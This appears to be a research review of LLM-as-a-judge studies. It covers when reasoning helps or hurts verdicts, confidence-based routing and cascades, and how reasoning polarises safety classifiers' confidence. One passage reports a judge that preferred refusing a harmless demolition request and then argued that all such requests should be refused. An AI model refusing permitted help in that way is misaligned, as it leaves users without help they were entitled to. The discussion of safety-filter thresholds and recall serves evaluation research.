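Reasoning helps when the judge has to check something, as in the problem about factors of 7. It is unnecessary when the better answer is clear from the text. In an RM-Bench comparison, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning.

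Reasoning can hurt when it brings in irrelevant considerations. The example given is the medical question about vibration sense described earlier, but its details make it a less clear case of overthinking. Without reasoning, the judge correctly preferred answer B, but for a poor reason. It treated three of the options as correct and chose B partly because B committed to one of them. With reasoning, the judge tried to work out which option was right and settled on the wrong one. It lacked medical knowledge, which further reasoning could not supply.

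This may explain why reasoning helps so little on knowledge questions, even though the judge must work out the verdict. A judge can check a sum by redoing it, but if it can't recall a fact, more reasoning may only produce a more elaborate argument for its guess. This explanation is a hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues give one published example of each pattern and don't count how often each occurs.

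Laddha and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that irrelevant considerations can mislead a judge that reasons. They told judges to adopt various roles, including a strict academic reviewer who penalises vagueness, missing steps and incorrect terminology, none of which affects whether a final answer matches the reference. In this role, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned, because it began to reject correct answers, but only from 88.2% to 86.9% when it judged fast.

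Across six roles, reasoning made three of the five judges more sensitive to the role and two less sensitive. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by 10.5 points across roles with fast verdicts, but by 6.2 points with reasoned ones.

Arguments from other judges can also lower a judge's accuracy. Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B give reasoned verdicts and then debate any disagreements. Accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. When the copies disagreed at the start, the one with the correct verdict changed its verdict in 35–40% of cases.

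### Predicting the benefit from the text

If the kind of task determines whether reasoning helps, the benefit should be predictable before the judge begins. Zhang and colleagues built RACER to try to predict it. RACER is a router, a small program that sends each item to either the fast or the reasoning mode.

They first ran both modes on about 40,000 pairs of answers, half from a general collection and half from mathematics and code. For each item and mode, they recorded a reward r, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. They also recorded token use c relative to the non-reasoning mode, so c is 1 for that mode.

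The router doesn't see either verdict. It receives an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question and the two answers, and a four-layer neural network turns this into a probability of using the reasoning mode. Training aims to

maximise the average of r, while keeping the average of c at or below a budget C.

To enforce the budget, training puts a price, λ, on tokens. The price rises when the router spends too much and falls when it spends too little. Leaving aside some refinements, the router should choose reasoning when

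expected reasoning gain on the item > λ × extra cost.

When the budget is large enough, λ falls to zero, and the router should skip reasoning only where it predicts that reasoning will reduce accuracy. If the router is then more accurate than a judge that always reasons, some of those predictions must be correct.

The "robust" part of RACER deals with data that differ from the training set. Zhang and colleagues consider all the ways of reweighting the training items that stay within a fixed statistical distance of the original mix, and train the router for the worst one. In practice, each item receives a weight proportional to

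exp((average reward − the item's reward) / τ).

Items the router handles badly therefore get more weight, and a smaller τ increases the difference. In the main tests τ was 1, so an item with a wrong verdict counted about 2.7 times as much as one with a right verdict. A similar formula gives more weight to expensive items, but Zhang and colleagues switched it off for those tests.

They tested the two kinds of reweighting separately by training on one collection and testing on another. Reasoning cost 4.7 times as much as the non-reasoning mode on the test collection, compared with 11.2 times on one training collection and 3.4 times on the other. When the test items were cheaper than the training items, reweighting by reward gave the highest accuracy. When they were more expensive, reweighting by cost kept the router within its budget but reduced its accuracy somewhat.

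The clearest results come from a pair of Llama-based judges. The table compares the router with random choices that use reasoning equally often.

| Policy | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 1.00 | 67.3% |
| Router, budget of 2 | 2.05 | 79.4% |
| Random choice, same share of items | 2.44 | 73.0% |
| Router, budget of 3 | 2.89 | 80.9% |
| Random choice, same share of items | 3.15 | 76.1% |
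| Always reason | 4.12 | 79.9% |

The random policy's accuracy implies that the router with a budget of 2 used reasoning on about 45% of items. It chose those items well enough to obtain about 96% of the total benefit of reasoning. An item's text is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether reasoning is needed.

It is much weaker evidence about where reasoning does harm. The best router was only 0.9 points more accurate than always reasoning. For comparison, reasoning turned 6.7% of all verdicts on RewardBench from right to wrong in Wu and colleagues' experiment, although some of those changes were probably random and so impossible to predict. The Llama comparison also uses two different models, because the reasoning judge had received extra training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

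The Qwen3 results are harder to interpret. With a budget of 4, the router's average accuracy over the three benchmarks was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. Another table gives 78.4%, 86.5% and 87.9% for always reasoning. If these figures are comparable, the router lost about six points with the smallest model and gained about two with the largest. But the router's reported accuracy for the 4B model is 85.8% in one table and 86.7% in another, so Zhang and colleagues probably averaged the results in different ways.

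Simpler routers came close to RACER. One that looks up the most similar past items scored 71.3%, 84.1% and 86.8%, and used fewer tokens. Much of the information useful for routing may be the subject of the question. Zhang and colleagues did not include a baseline that used reasoning for all mathematics and code and for nothing else, which would have been informative.

When asked whether they needed to reason, the three Qwen3 models answered yes for more than 99% of items, including the many on which reasoning made no difference, so their answers were useless for deciding when to use reasoning.

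### Matters of taste

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that reasoning helps more when there is nothing to check, though one might expect it to help less. The paper introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test made up of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. After a screening step removed texts with serious errors, trained annotators scored each remaining text for creativity, style and emotional effect. The test includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

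In the headline result, reward models that reason before scoring reached 81.8%, while scalar reward models averaged 52.7%. The first figure is the best English score of any reasoning model, and the second is the average of four scalar models over both languages. Averaging both groups in the same way gives the reasoning models 64.6% and shrinks the gap from 29 points to about 12.

Most of the remaining gap comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two reasoning models average 58.1%. On the English texts, the better of them scored 62.5% and the best scalar model scored 62.6%. Two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters differ by 25 points in English, so something other than reasoning must have a large effect. The models also differ in their training data and underlying language model, and one of the four scalar models was designed to score mathematics.

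There may also be a copying error, because two scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. If one set of scores is wrong, the average for the scalar models is wrong too.

Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose models as judges and found almost no correlation between having a reasoning mode and accuracy (r = 0.08). But they counted two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, as standard models, and they asked every judge to justify its choice, so they did not compare fast verdicts with reasoned ones.

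*How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, in which the same models rated the creativity of images with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not meaningfully improve agreement with human ratings, and ratings made with and without it were strongly correlated. The reasoning did contain relevant information, because a second model that saw only the reasoning, with all digits removed, could predict ratings that correlated with the human ones (r = 0.53 for AI-generated images and 0.40 for sketches). The reasoning seems to have expressed an impression that the judge could have turned into a rating anyway.

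Laddha and colleagues' results on open-ended scoring depend on whose scores count as correct. The standard for SummEval, a set of news summaries, is human experts' scores, while for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, it is the scores of two much larger language models. The table compares Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a further-trained version that always reasons at length. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the judge puts the items in the same order as the standard and 0 means no relationship.

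| Test | Standard | Phi-4 | Phi-4-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Two large models | 0.215 | 0.570 |
| SummEval, overall | Human experts | 0.520 | 0.479 |
| SummEval, coherence | Human experts | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| SummEval, consistency with the article | Human experts | 0.555 | 0.486 |
| SummEval, fluency | Human experts | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| SummEval, relevance | Human experts | 0.482 | 0.492 |

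The reasoning version agrees much more with the large models but slightly less with people. The smaller Phi-4-mini and its reasoning version show the same pattern. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with open-ended scoring, but only the MT-Bench result supports this, and agreement with another model isn't the same as accuracy.

Models and people can differ widely in their opinions. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people and a group of AI judges compared short stories written by reasoning models with stories by earlier or non-reasoning ones. The AI judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs. People preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's about 60% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's to those of its non-reasoning counterpart 42.9% of the time. A judge trained to agree with those AI judges would move further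 from human taste.

Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning both had 8,192 tokens available for open-ended scoring, and they differ in training as well as in how much they reason. The SummEval results therefore don't show that reasoning itself reduced agreement with people. Agreement fell most on consistency with the article, which a judge can check against the source, so the results also don't fit the idea that harm is greatest on matters of taste.

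### Which distinction predicts harm better

Whether a task is verifiable is a poor predictor of whether reasoning will help a judge. Mathematics is verifiable, yet reasoning lowered most judges' accuracy on it in one of the two studies that seemed to conflict and raised accuracy in the other. Laddha and colleagues advise using fast verdicts for verifiable tasks, but they tested only judges that had a reference answer, so their advice should apply only to such judges.

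The distinction between derived and read-off verdicts does better because it accounts for this reversal, but it has two exceptions. Some judges can't reliably read off a verdict even when given the answer, and reasoning helps them. On some derived verdicts, particularly those that depend on knowledge, the judge may be unable to work out the answer however long it reasons. On matters of taste, the best-controlled evidence suggests that reasoning makes little difference.

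The distinction is also better at predicting where reasoning helps than where it hurts. On mathematics with a reference answer, the median loss from reasoning was less than three points on every set. On RewardBench's mathematics and code, where the judge had no reference answer, skipping the reasoning lowered the accuracy of Jayarao and colleagues' judges by about fifteen points. When it is unclear whether a judge can read off the verdict, letting it reason is safer.

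## The judge's confidence before it reasons

The type of task helps predict where reasoning will improve a judge's verdicts, but it is less useful for predicting where reasoning will make them worse. The judge's confidence in its verdict before reasoning may also be a predictor. When a judge is already almost sure of the correct verdict, reasoning can't help much and might lead it to a wrong one, so developers have built judges that reason only when they are unsure. These judges use fewer tokens, but they avoid harm only if reasoning would have made their confident verdicts less accurate.

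### Reading confidence from a fast verdict

Just before a judge writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose it gives 0.70 to "A" and 0.30 to "B". Wu and colleagues measure confidence as the gap between these probabilities, here 0.40. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the probabilities' natural logarithms, here 0.85. Others use the larger probability, 0.70. If the two probabilities add up to one, all three measures rank items in the same order.

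The verdict probabilities add up to less than one when the judge assigns some probability to other tokens, such as "Both" or "The". This leakage can mean that the judge has no clear verdict, so Wu and colleagues measure it separately.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) notes that many companies no longer expose token probabilities, and that reasoning models write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict's probability doesn't measure their initial confidence. The alternatives are to run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same verdict, or to prompt it to state its confidence as a number.

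A model's stated confidence has worked badly for deciding when it should reason. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, using seven sets of ordinary questions rather than judging tasks. Each model answered directly, and reasoned only if its confidence fell below a threshold. They used a tenth of the questions to choose a threshold that would lose at most one point of accuracy. With stated confidence, all three models still had to reason on about 99% of questions or more. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3 judges nearly always answered yes when asked whether they needed to reason.

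No other measure worked for every model. The gap between the two most likely tokens let GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, skip reasoning on 32% of questions, but it didn't let either Qwen3 model skip any. The best measure for Qwen3-32B was the probability it gave to "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it was true, which let it skip reasoning on 26% of questions.

### Reasoning only when unsure

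Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow Thinking reward model is the judge from earlier sections that can give either kind of verdict. It first gives a fast verdict, and two measures then determine whether it reasons:

gap = |P(A) − P(B)|

token confidence = the average of −ln P(x) over the 20 likeliest tokens x other than A and B

Token confidence is high when the other tokens are very improbable, which means little leakage. The 8B judge reasons when

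gap < 0.642 and token confidence < 15.108.

Each threshold is the average of that measure over the training items the fast judge got right. A gap of 0.642 means probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. A token confidence of 15.108 means the other tokens have a typical probability of one in 3.6 million each.

If the judge gives 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B, and each of the next 20 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, the gap is 0.40 and the token confidence is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. Both are below their thresholds, so the judge reasons. If those 20 tokens each had a probability of one in ten million, token confidence would be 16.1, and the judge would keep A without reasoning despite the small gap.

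But the published results don't fit this rule. A judge that reasons only when both measures are low should reason less often than one that uses either measure alone, and so save more tokens. On RewardBench, Wu and colleagues report savings of 58% with the gap alone, 43% with token confidence alone and 39% with both. The order is similar on the other benchmarks and for the 4B judge. Unless the single-measure tests used different thresholds, the judge probably reasoned when either measure was low, which means it would also have reasoned in the second version of the example.

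Token confidence is also an odd measure of leakage, because it averages logarithms. A judge that gives 2% to one of 20 stray tokens and one in ten million to each of the others scores 15.5 and counts as confident, whereas a judge that gives one in a million to each of the 20 counts as unsure, even though it leaks only 0.002% in total.

These are the results for the 8B judge:

| Benchmark | Always fast | Always reasoned | Reasoned only when unsure | Tokens saved |
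|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |
| Average | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 22.5% |

A judge that reasoned only when unsure was as accurate as one that always reasoned, and it used 22.5% fewer tokens. On JudgeBench it scored 0.57 points higher before rounding, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that a judge can overthink some cases when it reasons, but the difference is four verdicts out of 700. On RM-Bench it scored 0.34 points lower, a difference of about 27 verdicts out of 7,962. Over all three benchmarks it got about 18 fewer verdicts right, and its average is higher only because each benchmark counts equally. For the 4B judge, reasoning only when unsure lowered average accuracy by a tenth of a point.

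### What the skipped reasoning would have done

Wu and colleagues also ran the reasoning that their judge skipped, so we can estimate how many correct verdicts it would have made wrong. On RM-Bench, the judge kept 2,860 fast verdicts, of which 142 were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected 46 of those. The judge finished with only 27 fewer correct verdicts than one that always reasoned, so reasoning must also have made about 19 correct verdicts wrong. Their other counts give the rates for the items on which the judge was unsure.

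| RM-Bench items | Verdicts | Fast accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2,860 | 95.0% | 32% | 0.7% | +0.9 points |
| Unsure | 5,102 | 71.9% | 63% | 8.5% | +11.6 points |

Reasoning would rarely have changed a confident verdict, so skipping it mostly avoided redundant work. Across all three benchmarks, it would have made about 46 of the 5,473 correct confident verdicts wrong and corrected 64 of the 214 wrong ones. The difference between 64 and 46 is small enough to be chance, so it is unclear whether reasoning helps or hurts confident verdicts overall.

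On RM-Bench, about 312 of the 331 correct verdicts that reasoning made wrong were on items where the judge was unsure before it reasoned. Reasoning also corrected the most errors on these items. Low confidence therefore predicts that reasoning will change the verdict, but not whether the change will be an improvement. Skipping reasoning when the judge is confident can save tokens, but it would not prevent most of the errors that reasoning introduces.

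(The counts for the unsure items are usable only for RM-Bench. For RewardBench, one of Wu and colleagues' tables has reasoning repairing 671 wrong verdicts and another has 436, and the JudgeBench counts also differ.)

### JEV, a judge that never reasons in writing

The largest study of judges' initial confidence compares two different models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label but writes no text. They took the largest probability as JEV's confidence.

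They compared JEV with 16 other judges on 5,172 items: 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, 3,000 short answers from HaluEval to check against supplied evidence, 150 final answers to check against a reference, and 172 easy items as controls. The main comparison was with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 verdicts and typically took 1.9 seconds per verdict, while JEV cost $0.04 per 1,000 and took 0.15 seconds.

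The two judges tied on RewardBench at 92.5%. JEV scored 1.1 points lower than the other judge on HaluEval (87.3% against 88.4%) and 14.5 points lower on JudgeBench (78.6% against 93.1%).

Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by how many of 13 other language-model judges got it wrong, so that the measure didn't depend on the verdicts of the two judges they were comparing. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 13.1 points on items that three to five of the 13 got wrong, and by 15.3 points on items that six to nine got wrong. On the 311 items that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%. Guessing would have scored far higher, and Li and colleagues think many of these items have the wrong answer marked as correct.

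The deficit also depended on whether the judge had to work out the verdict. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, refusals and factual claims with evidence supplied, but it trailed by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. On code, both judges scored 99–100% on RewardBench's pairs, where the bug is visible in the text, but JEV trailed by 21.4 points on problems where the judge had to trace what the program would do.

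JEV was less confident on most of these weak spots. On the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV scored 94.7% and GPT-6 scored 94.4%. On the other 1,106 items, JEV scored 67.7% and GPT-6 scored 75.0%. The two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1.

The pattern resembles Wu and colleagues' results, including the losses. Where JEV's confidence was below 0.6, it was wrong on 96 items and right on 118. GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96, but the overall scores imply that GPT-6 was wrong on about 32 of the 118. Replacing JEV's low-confidence verdicts with GPT-6's would therefore have introduced about one error for every two it corrected.

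But JEV and GPT-6 differ in much more than reasoning. GPT-6 may know more or be better at judging even when it answers without reasoning first, and JEV's size and training are secret. The study therefore shows when a second opinion from a stronger judge is worth paying for, but it can't isolate the effect of reasoning within one judge.

### Sending unsure verdicts to GPT-6

Li and colleagues then built a cascade that accepts JEV's verdict when JEV's confidence is high and otherwise sends the pair to GPT-6. JEV judges each pair in both orders, and the cascade averages the probabilities. Li and colleagues used 96 pairs to choose a confidence threshold of 0.9, which they fixed before testing the cascade on 1,610 other pairs.

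| Test pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points at 41% of its cost. The whole gain came from RewardBench, where JEV was right more often than GPT-6 on the pairs that the cascade accepted. Errors in the benchmark may explain some of the gain, so it doesn't by itself show that GPT-6 overthinks easy pairs. A team member reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17, JEV on 5 and neither on 7. The 29 pairs came from a sample of 400, on which GPT-6 was 3.0 points more accurate than JEV if the reviewer's decisions are taken as correct.

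A threshold that works for one mix of items can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from that benchmark.

For a final test on two new sets of pairs, Li and colleagues used a more cautious rule and 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose the thresholds, which were 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade matched GPT-6's score of 90.2% on 570 pairs, while JEV alone scored 76.1%. But it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

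### Confident and wrong

A judge that reasons only when unsure never reconsiders its confident mistakes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

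JEV's AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.73 on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues also tested it on 500 prompts from RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers had the same style and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. JEV's confidence seems to reflect how clearly one answer looks better, which depends partly on style.

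A stricter confidence threshold can compensate. On the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, JEV was wrong on only 5 of the 354 where its confidence was at least 0.99. A cascade with that threshold would be as accurate as GPT-6 but would send it 76% of the pairs.

A confidence threshold doesn't help when a judge's confidence carries no information about whether it is right. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general responses and asked whether each contained a made-up claim, without giving them evidence to check against. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%, all close to chance, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, also about chance.

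How informative this confidence is also depends on the judge. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence was at least 0.9 on only three of those 95. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the gap between the verdict tokens barely predicted such changes for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with an AUROC of 0.577 on JudgeBench.

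Reasoning doesn't necessarily fix a confident mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe a user who asked for the best way to "destroy" an old building on their own property. One answer refused, and the other explained how to arrange a safe demolition. The judge preferred the refusal at odds of about 276 to 1. When forced to reconsider, it argued that any request about destroying a building should be refused, and kept its verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, found that other language-model judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so passing those items to another judge would have corrected few of the errors.

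### The test that would settle the matter

The direct test is to sort one judge's fast verdicts into narrow bands of initial confidence and measure the correction rate (c) and corruption rate (h) in each band.

If the judge's confidence is accurate, so that verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, then by the arithmetic given earlier, reasoning lowers accuracy wherever confidence is greater than c/(c + h). It is not known how c and h change as confidence rises. If h stays the same, reasoning must lower accuracy once confidence is high enough. If h falls quickly enough, as it seems to on RM-Bench, reasoning on confident items wastes computation but doesn't lower accuracy.

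Chance matters more when verdicts are grouped by confidence than in an overall comparison. Suppose the judge draws each verdict at random from its initial probabilities, and reasoning only causes a second draw. That draw would make 45% of the right verdicts wrong at a confidence of 0.55, but only 5% at 0.95. The corruption rate would therefore fall with confidence even if reasoning had no effect, so each confidence band needs its own baseline from repeated runs. The top bands also need many items, since Wu and colleagues' 5,687 confident verdicts were too few to show whether reasoning helped or hurt on balance.

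No published study appears to report both rates for one judge across such bands. The closest is Zhu and colleagues' work on CAMEL, a judge built on Qwen3-14B. CAMEL first gives a fast verdict. If that verdict is less than about 148 times as likely as the other (a log gap below 5), it writes a short reflection and then a second verdict. This threshold is much stricter than Wu and colleagues'. To stop the reflection from just repeating the first verdict, Zhu and colleagues trained the judge on each item twice, once with A as the first verdict and once with B.

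CAMEL's average accuracy was 76.8% with fast verdicts, 81.1% when it reflected only if unsure, and 82.9% when it always reflected. Skipping reflection when it was confident therefore lowered its average accuracy, unlike in Wu and colleagues' results.

Zhu and colleagues also report accuracy with thresholds of 3, 5 and 7. Each time the threshold rises, the judge also reflects on a band of items about which it was more confident. Dividing the change in accuracy by the share of items added gives the approximate gain from reasoning in that band.

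| Log gap of the fast verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | +17 points | +24 points | +5 points |
| 3 to 5 | +3 points | +15 points | +5 points |
| 5 to 7 | +0.2 points | +7 points | −5 points |

On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the gain shrinks steadily as confidence rises but stays positive. The 5-point drop on JudgeBench is the only sign of harm among confident verdicts, and it is weak because it reflects a net loss of only about seven verdicts out of roughly 150. In Zhu and colleagues' main results, JudgeBench accuracy was 69.1% with a threshold of 5 and 71.6% when the judge always reflected. The same threshold gives 67.1% in the results used for the table, so the two sets of results come from different runs.

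These are net gains, so they don't show how many wrong verdicts were corrected and how many right ones were made wrong. For verdicts with a log gap above 5, Zhu and colleagues report that reflection would have corrected 10 of 61 errors on RewardBench, 385 of 877 on RM-Bench and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench. They don't report how many right verdicts it would have made wrong. On RewardBench, reflection would cancel its ten corrections if it made one in every 200 right verdicts wrong.

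Research on ordinary questions leaves the same gap. Calculations from Lewis-Lim and colleagues' overall scores show that reasoning changed between 6% and 9% of direct answers that were right into wrong ones, depending on the model. Yet their breakdown of outcomes has no category for these cases. It counts reasoning as "excess" whenever the direct answer was right, even if the final answer was wrong.

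In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) studied how a model could decide at the outset whether to think through a mathematics or science question. On hard science questions, a 7B model that skipped thinking whenever it stated high confidence scored 29.3%, against 47.5% when it always thought. When the decision was based on the probability of a trial answer instead, the model scored 47.0% but skipped thinking on only 4% of questions. A few methods scored higher than always thinking, but the largest gain, 6.7 points on a set of competition problems, appears to be a single problem out of 15. The study doesn't show how often thinking made a correct answer wrong at each level of confidence.

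*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) sorts changed verdicts by the judge's initial probability, but the verdicts changed because the researchers added misleading cues to the items, not because the judge reasoned.

Wu and colleagues may be able to run the full test without a new experiment, because they already have the initial probabilities and both kinds of verdict for 14,632 comparisons. They would only need to divide the comparisons into more than two bands.

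## What reasoning does to the judge's confidence

Developers can also read a judge's confidence after it has reasoned, from the probability it gives its final verdict. They use this to decide which verdicts to act on when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot is of little use if it often blocks harmless ones, so it should act only when the judge is very sure. Reasoning makes this harder because it tends to push the judge's probabilities towards 0 and 1, so that many wrong verdicts come with as much confidence as right ones.

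### More accurate overall, worse at a strict threshold

The main evidence comes from *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study at Apple that tested judges on two tasks. In safety classification, the judge marked a request or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. The nine tests for this task included ToxicChat, a set of messages from real conversations with chatbots. In hallucination detection, the judge marked an answer as faithful or unfaithful to a supplied document, in six tests on subjects such as medicine and finance.

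Of the 11 models, five were ordinary, three were built to reason, and three were trained specially for one of the tasks. For a fast verdict, the researchers wrote the model's output up to just before the verdict, then read the probabilities of the two labels. For a reasoned verdict, they let the model finish its reasoning and then did the same.

The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the judge flags as unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that it flags. In hallucination detection, unfaithful answers take the place of unsafe texts. Normally the judge flags any text whose "unsafe" probability is above 0.5, and raising this threshold lowers both rates. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of unsafe texts the judge still flags when the threshold is high enough that it flags no more than 1% of safe texts.

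These are the results for a version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety classification:

| Measure | Fast verdicts | Reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the normal threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |

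At the normal threshold, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts when it reasoned first, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If 1,000 out of 100,000 messages were unsafe, it would block 769 of them along with about 15,000 safe messages. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it would block only 990 safe messages but catch 138 unsafe ones, compared with 400 without reasoning.

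This is the largest drop in the study, and most of it appeared only after the special training. The untrained Llama-3-8B caught 31.8% of unsafe texts with fast verdicts and 29.5% with reasoned ones, at the same false positive rate. The training examples contained written reasoning before each label, so the model may have learned to treat the label as following almost certainly from the reasoning it had just written.

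Averaged over the tests, reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19 combinations of model and task, by 1 to 26 points, even though it raised accuracy in 16 of them. Single tests could go the other way. On CovidQA, a hallucination test, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. QwQ made few false alarms on that test even at the normal threshold, where it flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers.

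### How errors reach the top of the scale

To see where the confidence came from, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of each verdict. For one safe message from ToxicChat, the untrained Llama-3-8B started with a 9% probability that the message was unsafe, which climbed to 99% by the end of its reasoning. The average probability over all false positives also rose steadily towards certainty, in several models and on both tasks.

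Selection makes part of that average rise unavoidable, because a text counts as a false positive only if its final probability is above 50%. That explains why the curve ended above 50%, but not why it ended close to 100%.

Cases like the ToxicChat message were also uncommon. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts in its fast verdicts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others. However, it was too confident in the false alarms that remained.

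A small example shows how a judge can become more accurate and yet less useful. Suppose it scores 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts:

| "Unsafe" probability | Fast: safe texts | Fast: unsafe texts | Reasoned: safe texts | Reasoned: unsafe texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 10 | 400 | 80 | 850 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 190 | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | 800 | 220 | 920 | 150 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the fast verdicts are 79% accurate and the reasoned ones 88.5%. If the user can tolerate only ten false alarms, a threshold of 0.9 on the fast verdicts meets that limit and catches 400 unsafe texts. With reasoned verdicts, 80 safe texts get top scores, along with 850 unsafe ones. If the two groups are evenly mixed, a threshold that flags only ten of the safe texts also flags only an eighth of the unsafe ones, or about 106, so recall is 11% instead of 40%.

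If the user could tolerate 80 false alarms, the reasoned verdicts would be much better. The same reversal occurred with Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect hallucinations. Its fast verdicts had higher recall at a 1% false positive rate (46.5% against 35.4%), but its reasoned verdicts had slightly higher recall at 5%.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate falls only when safe texts move above unsafe ones in the ranking, or when so many scores round to exactly 1 that no threshold can separate them. Polarization alone need not cause either. If reasoning turned every 0.7 into 0.97 and every 0.8 into 0.98, the texts would stay in the same order, and a developer could recover the old recall by raising the threshold. But the trained safety classifier did rank texts less accurately when it reasoned, and its AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.855. On two of the nine safety tests, it caught no unsafe texts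 at a 1% false positive rate when it reasoned.

### Why one line of reasoning hides the doubt

A judge could reason about the same item in many ways, and its overall chance of choosing A is an average over all of them:

P(A | item) = Σ P(r | item) × P(A | item, r)

Suppose 60% of the lines of reasoning a judge might write lead to A and 40% lead to B, and the judge ends each one by giving the answer it reached a probability of 0.99. The judge's overall chance of choosing A is then about 0.6, but its confidence after any single line of reasoning is 0.99. That final probability leaves out the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the judge will write.

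Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found this narrowing in judges. They had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 9 and measured how widely it spread its probability over the scores. On RewardBench, with the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 when GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation first. When GPT-4o chose directly between two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

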